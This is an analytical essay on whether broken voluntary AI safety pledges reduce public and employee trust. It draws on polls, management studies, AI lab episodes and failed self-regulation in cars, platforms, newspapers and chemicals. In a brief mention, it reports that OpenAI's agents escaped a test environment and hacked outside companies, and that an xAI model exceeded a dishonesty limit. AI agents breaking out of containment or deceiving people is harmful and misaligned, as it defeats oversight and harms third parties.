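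| Pew Research Center | Confidence in "the U.S. government to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" | not too much or none | 62% (August 2024) | 67% (February 2026) |
| Gallup | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | "a lot" or "some" | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | Whether businesses are "doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI" | no | 73% (April 2025) | 76% (March 2026) |

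Pew's question about companies comes closest to measuring trust in AI developers. Confidence in companies did not change between Pew's two surveys. In that period, several companies missed the Seoul deadline, Google published a safety report late, and xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit for dishonesty.

The failures may still have reduced confidence. Suppose that one adult in ten heard of a broken pledge and one in ten of those lost confidence because of it. Overall confidence would fall by only 1 percentage point, and Pew's surveys can't reliably detect a change of less than about 2 points. Other changes may also have raised confidence in the meantime. For example, people may come to trust companies whose products they use, and the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's report on the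 latest survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

Confidence in the government to regulate AI did fall. Democrats became more sceptical than Republicans. This reversal probably had more to do with the change of president than with anything AI companies did. Trust in government may also be falling more generally. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (September 2026) found that Americans trusted government information on a range of major issues less than they did in 2024.

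Gallup's figures are even harder to explain by broken pledges. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose between 2023 and 2025, when AI companies were only partly keeping their first safety pledges, and fell only in 2026. The fall was steepest among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%. Over the same year, the share of this age group expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%, so worry about work may explain part of the fall. Gallup's question also covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank or an employer, so the answers may be a poor measure of trust in the companies that build the models.

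### Support for law, testing and industry proposals

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, though the size of the majority depends on how pollsters ask. In mid-March 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,116 US citizens about 25 industries each, drawn at random from a list of 45. Of the 683 people asked about AI, 59% wanted it to be "much more regulated" and 20% "somewhat more". AI had the highest share of "much more regulated" answers of any industry. Cryptocurrency came second with 44%, and "technology" in general received 24%.

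Two weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens whether AI itself should be more regulated, after asking whether they trusted it to do things such as make ethical decisions. 48% chose "much more" and 27% "somewhat more". The 11-point drop in "much more" is too large to be chance alone and probably comes from the different wording and setting. So a similar difference between polls taken before and after a broken pledge would not show that breaking the pledge had changed anyone's mind, unless both polls had asked the same question in the same way.

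Other pollsters also found majorities in favor of regulation. In early 2026, 65% of Americans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reported that in August, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

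If 67% of adults have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI and 75% want more regulation, at least 42% must hold both views. The two figures come from different polls, so the overlap is approximate, but it is too large to come only from sampling error. People who lose faith in companies' pledges can therefore demand a law even if they expect the government to enforce it badly.

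In a 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, Gallup found majorities in favour of government regulation, rules agreed between companies, and testing by independent experts. Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stronger regulation, reports that 72% supported independent testing. The results suggest many people see company rules as an addition to law, and they may keep supporting both even after a company breaks a pledge. However, the poll didn't make people choose between them, as a legislature with limited time might have to.

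A June 2026 poll comes closer to measuring how people receive a new proposal from the industry. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about regulations that AI companies had proposed. Of those surveyed, 43% thought the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public, and 15% thought both motives were equally important. The remaining 33% weren't sure.

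Suspicion was the most common response among people with an opinion. But the question was about motives, and a person can think a rule serves a company's interests and still support it. Verasight also didn't ask why people were suspicious, so the results don't separate people who had followed the weakening of the pause pledges from people who assume that every company lobbies for its own benefit.

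### What the public knows about the pledges

None of these polls asked whether people had heard of an AI safety pledge, let alone a broken one. Pollsters could easily ask, since a German government survey in June 2023 asked 1,506 people whether they had heard of the European Union's planned AI law. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed the answers and found that awareness depended mainly on whether people sought out information about AI. Awareness of company pledges is probably even more concentrated among people who follow the subject, because pledges receive less publicity than a major law.

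Lundgren and Tallberg tested more basic knowledge. Participants had to pick out the AI company from a list that included Anthropic, Maersk (shipping), Rio Tinto (mining) and Allianz (insurance), recognise an application of AI, and answer a question about deepfakes. Only about 23% got all three right. The share who recognised Anthropic may be higher, but people who had never heard of the company can't have lost trust in it over a particular promise.

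The people who answered all three questions correctly supported regulation more strongly, by 0.26 points on the seven-point scale, and more strongly preferred government rules to company rules. We would expect this if learning about the companies' record made people want laws. But well-informed people have also heard more about AI's dangers, and the survey does not show that these respondents knew about the pledges.

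A useful poll would describe a specific commitment, such as the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, and ask whether the companies had kept it, with "don't know" as an option. It should also include an invented pledge, because some people claim to have heard of things that don't exist. If 8% said companies had broken the real pledge and 6% said the same of the invented one, only about 2% would actually know of the broken pledge. Broken pledges could then hardly account for the 59% who lack confidence in AI companies. They might have contributed a little more than the 2% suggests, since people can forget a news story and keep the bad impression it left.

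### Other reasons for distrust

The polls suggest several other reasons people might distrust AI companies. Gottfried and colleagues reported that in Pew's February survey, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure. In May 2026, CBS News surveyed 2,064 Americans and found that large majorities believed AI companies were promoting the technology to gain power and replace workers.

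Distrust may also carry over from older technology companies. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), people who distrusted AI companies to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who trusted them by 14 points. The gap was 18 points for large technology companies and 23 for social media. Some AI developers, such as Google and Meta, are also large technology companies, and people may judge their AI pledges by how they have handled personal data or social media. Such distrust would come from earlier disappointments other than failed AI commitments.

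The hacking incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026 can't explain the low confidence Pew had already measured in February, though they may have lowered confidence further since. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. But over the same period, people became more worried about jobs, and several companies weakened their safety pledges.

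## Employees after failed programmes, including AI laboratory staff

The staff of an AI company may know its safety pledges at first hand, unlike most of the public. They can see whether a promised team gets its budget, and they have to carry out the next programme. Management researchers have studied how employees who remember a badly run reorganisation respond to the next one. These studies measure receptivity more directly than polls do, although none concerns AI.

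### What a bad history does to the next reorganisation

Bordia, Restubog and colleagues (2011), in *Haunted by the Past*, studied two organisations in the Philippines that had handled earlier changes badly and were starting new ones. One was a property developer about to merge with another firm. Its senior managers had once created satellite offices and reassigned employees without consulting them. The other was a university whose earlier restructuring had led to "a string of lawsuits", according to *Dealing with the Ghosts of Change Management*, strategy+business' summary of the research. The university now planned to overhaul first-year teaching, which meant reassigning, relocating or dismissing teachers.

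Bordia and colleagues measured the history of change management in two ways. With help from the human resources department, they first sorted employees by whether they had reason to resent how managers had handled earlier changes. They then asked employees how well the organisation had managed change in the past. 155 people at the developer and 124 at the university answered.

Employees who had been through badly managed changes thought worse of how their organisation handled change. Because of those beliefs, they trusted it less, were less satisfied with their jobs and were less open to the new change. They were also more cynical about change and more inclined to leave. A reassignment without consultation therefore had these effects to the extent that employees concluded from it that their organisation generally handled change badly.

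Within two years, 19% of the university employees had left. Bordia told Social Science Space's *Change Management* (2011) that he was surprised that employees' beliefs about past changes predicted departures better than their own intentions to leave. strategy+business reports that the survey answers as a whole predicted who would leave with 87% accuracy. That is only six percentage points better than predicting that everyone would stay, which would have been right 81% of the time.

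### From a bad memory to a resignation

Rafferty and Restubog (2010), in *The Impact of Change Process and Context on Change Reactions and Turnover*, traced the steps in between. They also studied 155 employees of a merging property developer in the Philippines, and Restubog worked on both papers, so these may be the same people as in the first half of *Haunted by the Past*. If so, the two results don't independently support each other.

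The employees filled in one questionnaire when managers announced the merger and another seven months later, when their jobs were changing. Fifteen months after that, the researchers obtained records of who had resigned. The first questionnaire included eight questions about the past, such as whether the company had managed earlier changes well. It also measured commitment to the merger, meaning that employees wanted to support it because they believed in its benefits. This is close to receptivity as defined here.

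The table shows how strongly each factor was linked to the next. A coefficient of 0.5 means that people one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher on the first factor were on average half a standard deviation higher on the second, with the other factors in the model held equal.

| Link | Coefficient | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor change history → commitment to the merger | −0.27 | yes |
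| Poor change history → anxiety about the merger | 0.12 | no |
| Good information about the merger → commitment | 0.66 | yes |
| Commitment → job satisfaction seven months later | 0.55 | yes |
| Commitment → intention to leave seven months later | −0.25 | yes |
| Intention to leave → resignation | 0.66 | yes |

Employees whose view of the company's past was one standard deviation worse were about 0.4 points less committed to the merger on a seven-point scale, but they were not significantly more anxious about it. Rafferty and Restubog suggest that a bad history mainly affects what people believe about a new change, not how they feel about it. In the reputation model, too, a past failure is information about what to expect.

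The link to resignations is much weaker because it passes through three steps. Multiplying the coefficients (−0.27 × −0.25 × 0.66) gives about 0.04, so a considerably worse memory of past changes barely raises the tendency to resign by this route. The overall correlation between change history and resignation was higher, at 0.19, but modest. If AI staff react in the same way, a failed safety programme will mostly lead to half-hearted work on the next one, and counting only resignations will miss most of the damage.

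The factor for good information, which had a large coefficient, was the employees' own rating of what they had been told, and those with worse memories of earlier programmes gave lower ratings. The coefficient is therefore weak evidence that a company can overcome a bad record through better communication. The company also held two formal information sessions of about two hours each. People who attended were less anxious but no more committed. In interviews with some of those who stayed away, more cited distrust of senior management than practical obstacles. An AI company that presents a new safety programme to its staff may similarly fail to reach the people who most doubt it.

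Rafferty and Restubog's later study, *Why do employees' perceptions of their organization's change history matter?* (2017), deals more directly with broken promises. It followed 252 employees of a Philippine manufacturer from the announcement of a restructuring in 2009, with a second survey after six months and resignation records two years later. The researchers proposed that a poor history of change makes employees more likely to judge a new change negatively, for example as a threat. In their account, that judgement makes employees more likely to feel that the company has violated their psychological contract, the unwritten set of obligations they believe it owes them, and therefore more likely to leave.

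### Whether the history is the cause

In the merger study, employees described the company's past and their view of the merger in the same questionnaire. Employees who already disliked the merger or their jobs may have remembered earlier changes as worse than they were. Rafferty and Restubog acknowledge that a generally gloomy outlook could make two unrelated answers correlate.

*Haunted by the Past* partly answers this objection, because it did not rely only on employees' memories to sort them. But it sorted them into just two groups, which Bordia later called "a rather blunt measure". The groups may also have differed in other ways. For example, managers may find it easiest to move people in weak positions, who then have more to fear from the next reorganisation whatever they remember of the last. In follow-up interviews at the merging developer, employees who had reported a worse history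 were also more likely to say that the merger had a major impact on them.

Rafferty and Restubog describe an experiment that avoids these problems. Devos, Buelens and Bouckenooghe (2007) varied trust and the record of past changes in a simulated organisation. Participants were significantly less open to a new change when a poor record came with low trust than in any other condition. A failed programme may therefore reduce openness most where staff already distrust their managers, while staff who trust them may blame bad luck. The participants did not have to live with the outcome, though, so the size of the effect in a real company is uncertain.

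It is also unclear how far the results apply outside the Philippines. Rafferty and Restubog think Filipino employees are more used to accepting decisions from above, so the effect could be stronger in Western countries, but they did not test this. A study of 763 airline employees in the United States, *Cognitive Appraisal as a Mechanism Linking Negative Organizational Shocks and Intentions to Leave*, at least points to a similar mechanism, in which a sense of threat is a key link between several features of a restructuring, including the company's record of managing change, and the intention to leave.

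The biggest difference from AI safety pledges is that these programmes were reorganisations, which employees often have good reason not to want, even if they expect managers to run them well. A safety pledge mostly protects people outside the company, and many of the staff who work on it presumably want it to succeed. They may doubt that the company will keep the pledge, but they are unlikely to resist it. Their cynicism could even make them press for a stricter programme, and a questionnaire on openness to change would not detect that.

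### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led the new team, called Superalignment. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. The pledge had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have claimed that it still had three years to keep it, even though the team that was supposed to use the computing power no longer existed.

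When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned a little earlier, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. Both statements were about OpenAI, and Leike's distrust evidently did not extend to every AI company, since he moved to Anthropic the same month to continue similar research, although Anthropic's safety policy was also voluntary.

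In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies could not all be relied on to share information about risks voluntarily. Yet they asked the companies for another voluntary commitment, to let staff raise concerns anonymously and not to retaliate against those who spoke out. This fits the idea that people can learn from a failed commitment how to design the next one, since the signatories wanted a promise that would help employees expose breaches of other promises.

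### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, which led the company to publish principles that ruled out using AI for weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Google removed both exclusions in February 2025. Two senior executives justified this by saying that democracies should lead AI development amid global competition. Some employees mocked the decision on an internal message board, and the president of the Alphabet Workers Union objected that Google had not consulted its staff.

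These reactions show that some employees were angry, but not whether they would have believed a replacement. A later letter provides a little more evidence on that question. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies had asked their employers to resist American military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI use. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

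The Google employees who signed were therefore asking for voluntary limits from a company that had already withdrawn one such promise. They must have thought these limits worth having, though they may have doubted that Google would keep them without public pressure. Demanding a law instead would have been awkward, because the government was itself pressing for looser limits.

### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

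On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It soon had 1,171 signatures, and more than 1,200 a day later. The employees warned that AI may soon automate much of AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing such development.

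The signatories argued in this statement that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, which is a reason to doubt any promise of restraint that a company makes alone. They did not mention any broken pledge. They neither rejected voluntary commitments nor asked for a binding rule, and the tools they had in mind could include a treaty with penalties or an agreement between companies that each company could check.

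Failed pledges may have taught some signatories that no company can slow down alone. Leike, whose team had not received its promised computing power, signed the text. But so did Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Kaplan, who had defended the end of Anthropic's pause pledge with much the same argument. The shared text is consistent with executives having honestly learned this from experience, but also with their using it as an excuse for a promise the company did not want to keep.

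Some signatories added personal comments, which differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and called for coordination to slow the race. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted AI companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also describes two supporters with reservations. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that the governance tools would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

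Some press accounts went further than the signatories did. In a CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) said that they had urged the government to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more accurately reported that they had asked for tools to slow development if that ever became necessary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), but concluded that many employees were "terrified" of what might happen next. Someone like Sawyer could sign without being terrified, and Mowshowitz himself praised the statement for wording that people with different views of the risk could accept.

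The timing of the statement suggests another motive besides disappointment with pledges. A week earlier, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Who signs, who leaves and who stays silent

Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

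| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 96% of the employees in this count had not signed. Some may have disagreed with the statement, and others may not have seen it or may avoid public letters. The figures are rough because they rely on LinkedIn profiles, which can be out of date and include staff whose work is unrelated to frontier models.

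Anthropic's high share may have explanations other than its weakened pause pledge. Its chief executive had signed the statement and the company publicly supported it, so employees could sign without challenging their managers. OpenAI also endorsed the idea of pacing, so signing at either company did not mean accusing an employer of breaking its word. Anthropic may attract more people who already worry about AI risk, as Leike's move suggests.

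People who resign in protest take a greater risk, but they are even less typical. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he apparently gave up money, which makes his sincerity easier to believe. It doesn't show that a failed commitment drove him out, since a person can fear the technology while thinking that the company has kept every promise. Colleagues who shared his fears may have stayed because they could not afford to lose their shares or thought they could do more good inside the company.

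Departures also bias surveys of the employees who remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broken pledge leads 20 of a company's 100 safety staff to distrust its next one, and 12 of them resign. A survey of the remaining 88 would find only 8 who distrust the company, or about 9%, compared with 20% of the original staff. A journalist who interviewed only those who left would find that all of them distrusted it. Rafferty and Restubog reduced this problem by questioning employees when the merger was announced and then checking who had left. An AI company could do the same by asking staff about past safety programmes before launching a new one, and then recording who took part, who reported problems and who resigned.

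## What followed failed voluntary programmes in other industries

Carmakers, chemical firms and newspapers made voluntary commitments long before AI companies did, so we can now see how others responded when those commitments failed. Often there was little response because hardly anyone noticed the failure.

### Climate targets that ended in silence

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) checked whether 1,041 firms had met their targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 reported success, 88 had failed, and 320 had "disappeared", meaning that the researchers could find no published outcome. The failure rate could therefore range from about one in twelve, if all of those 320 met their targets, to two in five, if none did.

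The firms that failed rarely drew attention to it. Lu, Kim and Jiang found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms, according to *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of an earlier version of the research. Only 26 of these reports acknowledged that the firm had fallen short, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "missing". None of the 88 firms issued a press release about it. News media covered three of the failures, and all three firms had already admitted them in their own reports.

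The 633 firms that met their targets also got little news coverage. The researchers found 14 news articles about these firms' outcomes, six of which followed a press release from the firm. Journalists seem to have lost interest in the targets whether or not firms met them.

Lu and colleagues then looked for penalties against the firms that missed their targets. They found no significant adverse change in share prices, trading volumes, the tone of news coverage, rating agencies' environmental scores, or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Yet when firms had first announced the same targets, the tone of their news coverage and their environmental scores had improved significantly.

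With only 88 failures, though, the tests could easily have missed a moderate penalty. Researchers usually measure how share prices react to news with an event study. They take a firm's return over the few days around the news and subtract the return they would expect from movements in the wider market. They attribute the difference, called the abnormal return, to the news. In the same team's later and larger study, abnormal returns over five days had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If returns vary as much around news of a missed target, the average fall would have to be at least 1.2% for a sample of 88 firms to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A fall of 0.5%, which would cost a company worth $10 billion about $50 million, would probably go undetected.

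The later study also casts doubt on whether investors would want to punish a missed target. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, used a language model to pick out 2,417 announcements of new targets from news headlines between 2006 and 2023. Share prices fell by an average of 0.235% more than expected around the announcement. They fell further for more credible firms, by an extra 0.62 percentage points if an outside body had thoroughly checked the firm's emissions figures and by an extra 0.48 points if the firm had published them for longer than usual. The more credible firms also went on to cut their emissions per unit of revenue by more.

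Jiang and colleagues conclude that investors see cutting emissions as expensive and put a lower value on firms they expect to make cuts. If so, a falling share price is a sign that investors believe the firm's promise. Shareholders may likewise be relieved when a company abandons a target, and some had pressed BP and Shell to scale theirs back. The lack of a market penalty for failure is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone lost trust.

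The finding on credibility suggests that audiences distinguish between promises, but the finding is modest. The team's models explain only about 1% of the variation in returns, and the team measured credibility by how a firm reports its emissions or how raters score it, not by whether it kept earlier targets. Studies also disagree on whether share prices rise or fall on average after such announcements. *The Impact of Voluntary Carbon Goal Announcements on Stock Returns*, which covers 188 announcements by American firms between 2018 and 2024, found that they rose by 0.65%.

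For AI pledges, the work on the 2020 targets mainly supports the reputation model's prediction that a failure does little harm if nobody hears of it. It can't show how people treat a new promise when they know the old one failed. A closer test would compare how raters and journalists received the 2030 targets of firms that had missed their 2020 targets and firms that had met them.

When a whole industry makes a promise to a government, somebody is more likely to check whether it was kept. Four such promises, on cars, online disinformation, newspapers and chemicals, fell short in some way, and the authorities responded in quite different ways.

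### The carmakers' promise on carbon dioxide

In 1998, the association of European carmakers promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise for 2009. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, assessed the European agreement and noted with approval that the target was "clearly quantified" and tied to an official test procedure.

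The average new car emitted 163 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2004, down from 186 in 1995, according to the European Commission's *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007). The industry had made half the required reduction in nine of the thirteen years before the European deadline. The Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach to reduce CO2* (2010) contains the final figures.

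| Carmakers | 2000 | 2006 | Deadline year | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 169.2 | 159.7 | 152.3 (2008) | 140 |
| Japanese | 179.6 | 161.4 | 142.6 (2009) | 140 |
| Korean | 184.2 | 164.3 | 141.8 (2009) | 140 |

The European carmakers clearly missed their target. The Japanese and Korean carmakers came within three grams of theirs, partly because the financial crisis changed what people bought in 2009.

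In February 2007, before the deadline, the Commission announced that it would propose a law, and the EU adopted one in 2009. The law set an average of 130 grams for all new cars, which manufacturers had to meet for 65% of their cars in 2012 and for all of them from 2015. According to the European Parliament, a manufacturer paid €5 per car for the first gram above its limit, so one that sold a million cars and exceeded its limit by one gram would owe €5 million.

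The European Commission justified turning to law by writing that "the voluntary agreement did not succeed". Officials have rarely drawn the connection so directly. But the Commission had other reasons. The EU wanted to reach 120 grams by 2012, which would have required further measures even if the carmakers had kept their word. The European Parliament had already called for mandatory limits, and a month earlier the Commission had proposed that the EU commit to cutting its total emissions by at least a fifth by 2020.

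Governments had also fallen short. The strategy relied on fuel-economy labels and car taxes as well as the industry's pledge, but the Commission found that the labels had had no visible impact and called the use of taxes disappointing. Most of the reductions came from better car technology, which was the industry's part. The carmakers still got a binding rule, although they had arguably done more than anyone else to carry out the strategy.

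The law also covered the Japanese and Korean manufacturers, who nearly kept their promise. In 2006, just before the Commission decided, their cars still emitted slightly more than the Europeans'. The Commission therefore had no reason to exempt them on the evidence it had at the time, although their inclusion looks like spillover.

The industry's political influence probably softened the law but did not prevent it. In *Commission to present revised CO2 emission reduction strategy for cars on Wednesday*, Agence Europe described an intense controversy, fuelled by German carmakers and the German government. It already considered legislation "a given" but expected a compromise. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued that carmakers had been delaying and diluting targets since 1993. Parliament and member states defended the gradual introduction as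 giving manufacturers time to plan. By 2010, the European Commission thought it unlikely that the EU would reach the equivalent of 120 grams in 2012.

The pledge may have delayed legislation by several years, as the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues on industry-wide programmes would lead us to expect. It also left a working system for measuring the emissions of newly registered cars. The European Union (2009) built its law on that system, so regulators did not first have to agree on how to measure compliance.

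### The disinformation code

In 2018, Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed an EU code of practice on disinformation. They promised, among other things, to cut off advertising revenue to sites that spread disinformation, label political advertisements, close fake accounts and help researchers. Before the signing, an advisory group of media, consumer and academic representatives objected that the code had no measurable objectives and no means of enforcement.

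The European Commission reached a similar verdict in a September 2020 assessment. It credited the code with making the platforms more open about their policies, but found that they applied it unevenly across countries and services, used different definitions and had left important matters out. The code also lacked good indicators, so the Commission could not say how much disinformation the signatories had prevented. The platforms' failure, unlike the carmakers', did not involve missing a numerical target.

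The next step was another voluntary code. The Commission told the signatories in 2021 what it expected, and in June 2022 a larger group of 34 signed a strengthened version with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Meanwhile, the EU was passing the Digital Services Act, which lets the Commission fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In July 2025, the code became a code of conduct under that law. Signing is still voluntary, but auditors check whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they sign, and the Commission uses the code as a benchmark when it judges whether they are doing enough to reduce risks as the law requires.

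Officials said that self-regulation had reached its limits and that they wanted "co-regulation", in which companies write detailed commitments within a legal framework. Much disinformation is legal, and a government that orders platforms to remove it risks becoming a censor, which gave officials another reason not to turn the code directly into law.

The link to the law made some companies less willing to take part in the code. Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, left in 2023. In January 2025, Axios reported that Google had told the Commission it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments before they came under the new law. A company may sign a commitment that nobody can enforce but refuse the same commitment once it becomes enforceable. Leaving the code did not exempt Twitter from the law. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, now called X, €120 million under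 the Act, partly for failings in its advertising archive and in researchers' access to data, which the code had also addressed.

### British newspapers

British newspapers have promised to regulate themselves since 1953, when they set up a press council under threat of legislation. After complaints about intrusive reporting in the 1980s, a government committee under the lawyer David Calcutt recommended giving the industry one last chance to regulate itself. The newspapers replaced the council with the Press Complaints Commission, which began work in 1991 and promised to enforce a code of conduct.

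Two years later, Calcutt reviewed the new Complaints Commission, judged it ineffective and recommended a tribunal established by law. The government considered the proposal for more than two years and rejected it in 1995, saying it preferred self-regulation to statutory control of the press. The newspapers revised their code, and the Commission continued.

The Complaints Commission's worst failure was its handling of the phone-hacking scandal. Journalists at the *News of the World* had been listening to people's voicemail messages. In 2009 the Commission reported that it had found no evidence that the hacking was continuing, and it played down newspaper reports that the practice had been widespread. It withdrew that report in July 2011, after the *Guardian* revealed that the *News of the World* had hacked a murdered schoolgirl's phone. In November 2012 a public inquiry under Lord Justice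 Leveson concluded that the Commission had never really been a regulator. Leveson noted that his report was the seventh the government had commissioned on the press in less than 70 years.

Even Lord Justice Leveson did not recommend that the state regulate newspapers. He proposed a new self-regulatory body, independent of editors, and a law under which a separate organisation would check that the body met certain standards. The prime minister, David Cameron, accepted the principles but resisted the law because he feared it would give later governments a way to interfere with the press. Parliament and the government agreed instead to set up the checking organisation by royal charter, a formal grant from the Crown. Parliament also passed a provision that would have made publishers outside an approved regulator pay their opponents' legal costs in many cases, even when the publishers won.

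Most national newspapers responded by setting up another body of their own, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which opened in 2014 and has never applied for approval. Ministers never brought the provision on legal costs into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. Ministers again cited press freedom, which is a serious argument. But politicians also depend on newspapers for favourable coverage, and it is hard to tell how far they acted on principle and how far out of fear of the press.

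### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas escaping from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical producers started a safety programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the American industry association adopted it in 1988. The association's members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, transport and emergency planning. It made the programme a condition of membership, but let companies assess themselves and set no common limit on emissions.

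A 1986 American law required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so outsiders could measure pollution by members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. King and Lenox used these reports for *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) and found that members were improving more slowly than other chemical firms. They attributed this to the lack of outside checks and explicit penalties, which let companies join for the programme's good name and do little. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that plants whose owners took part released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants whose owners did not. But they also found that the programme had substantially reduced accidents, the danger that had prompted it.

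In the early 2000s, the American association began requiring its members to get certified by independent auditors. The auditors check whether a company has a proper system for managing risks, which is easier to certify than a fall in emissions. The industry made this change itself, so no public official gave a reason for it. The association presented certification as a way to make the programme more credible to outsiders, so it seems to have believed that its members' own assurances no longer convinced people.

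Congress did pass a law on one subject, the security of plants against terrorists, in 2006, but let it lapse in 2023. The association's members had already adopted their own security code, and the association supported a law partly because the code did not bind companies that had never joined. A voluntary programme can thus lead to law when the companies that spend money on it want their competitors to do the same.

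### Why only some failures led to law

The four histories differ in ways that could explain their different endings.

| Programme | Measurable target | Public verdict | Authority able to act | Industry's political weight | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers | yes | European Commission, 2007 | yes | high; it softened the law | binding limits |
| Disinformation code | hardly any in 2018 | European Commission, 2020 | only after the Digital Services Act | considerable | stronger code, later tied to law |
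| British newspapers | no | several official inquiries | no | very high | new industry bodies |
| Responsible Care | no common limit | academic studies | over pollution, not over the programme | high | outside certification |

A numerical target made it hard for the carmakers to argue that they had kept their promise. Because governments collected the figures themselves, the Commission could also check progress against the target and see years ahead that the carmakers were falling behind. The platforms could point to deleted accounts and new policies, but nobody knew whether these amounted to success. When nobody can measure how badly a programme has failed, a better-written programme seems the natural remedy, and the EU asked for one in 2021.

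A damning public verdict was not enough to end self-regulation. The verdict on the Press Complaints Commission was as damning as any in these histories, yet British newspapers still regulate themselves. The inquiries could only recommend a law, and ministers did not want to pass one. The European Commission, by contrast, judged the carmakers' pledge and also had the right to propose its replacement. It could attach consequences to the disinformation code only after the Digital Services Act had given it powers over the platforms.

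Political weight doesn't explain the outcomes by itself either. German carmakers were among the most influential companies in Europe and were still regulated by law, though later and more mildly than the EU had planned. Newspapers may have had more influence over politicians. But rules for newspapers and disinformation, unlike rules for cars, affect what people may publish, and in both cases officials gave freedom of expression as a reason for restraint. With so few cases, concern for free expression explains the outcomes about as well as any of the other four explanations.

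Officials were also more willing to accept another promise than we might expect. In three of the four cases, the authorities or the industry replaced the failed programme with another voluntary one, though usually on stricter terms, such as more detailed commitments or outside auditors. This is more consistent with people learning to design better programmes than with a general loss of faith in voluntary commitments. The carmakers' case comes closest to a shift to binding rules, but the Commission might have legislated anyway to reach its climate goals.

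Four chosen cases can suggest explanations like these, but they can't show how much a failed commitment raises the chance of a law. Historians are more likely to write about programmes that end in a scandal or a new law than about those that disappear, as the 320 climate targets did. If, in a hypothetical example, 10 of 100 failed programmes led to laws, and researchers wrote histories of 8 of those 10 but only 4 of the other 90, two thirds of the histories would end in a law, although only a tenth of the failures did. An estimate would also have to include programmes that succeeded, since governments sometimes write those into law.

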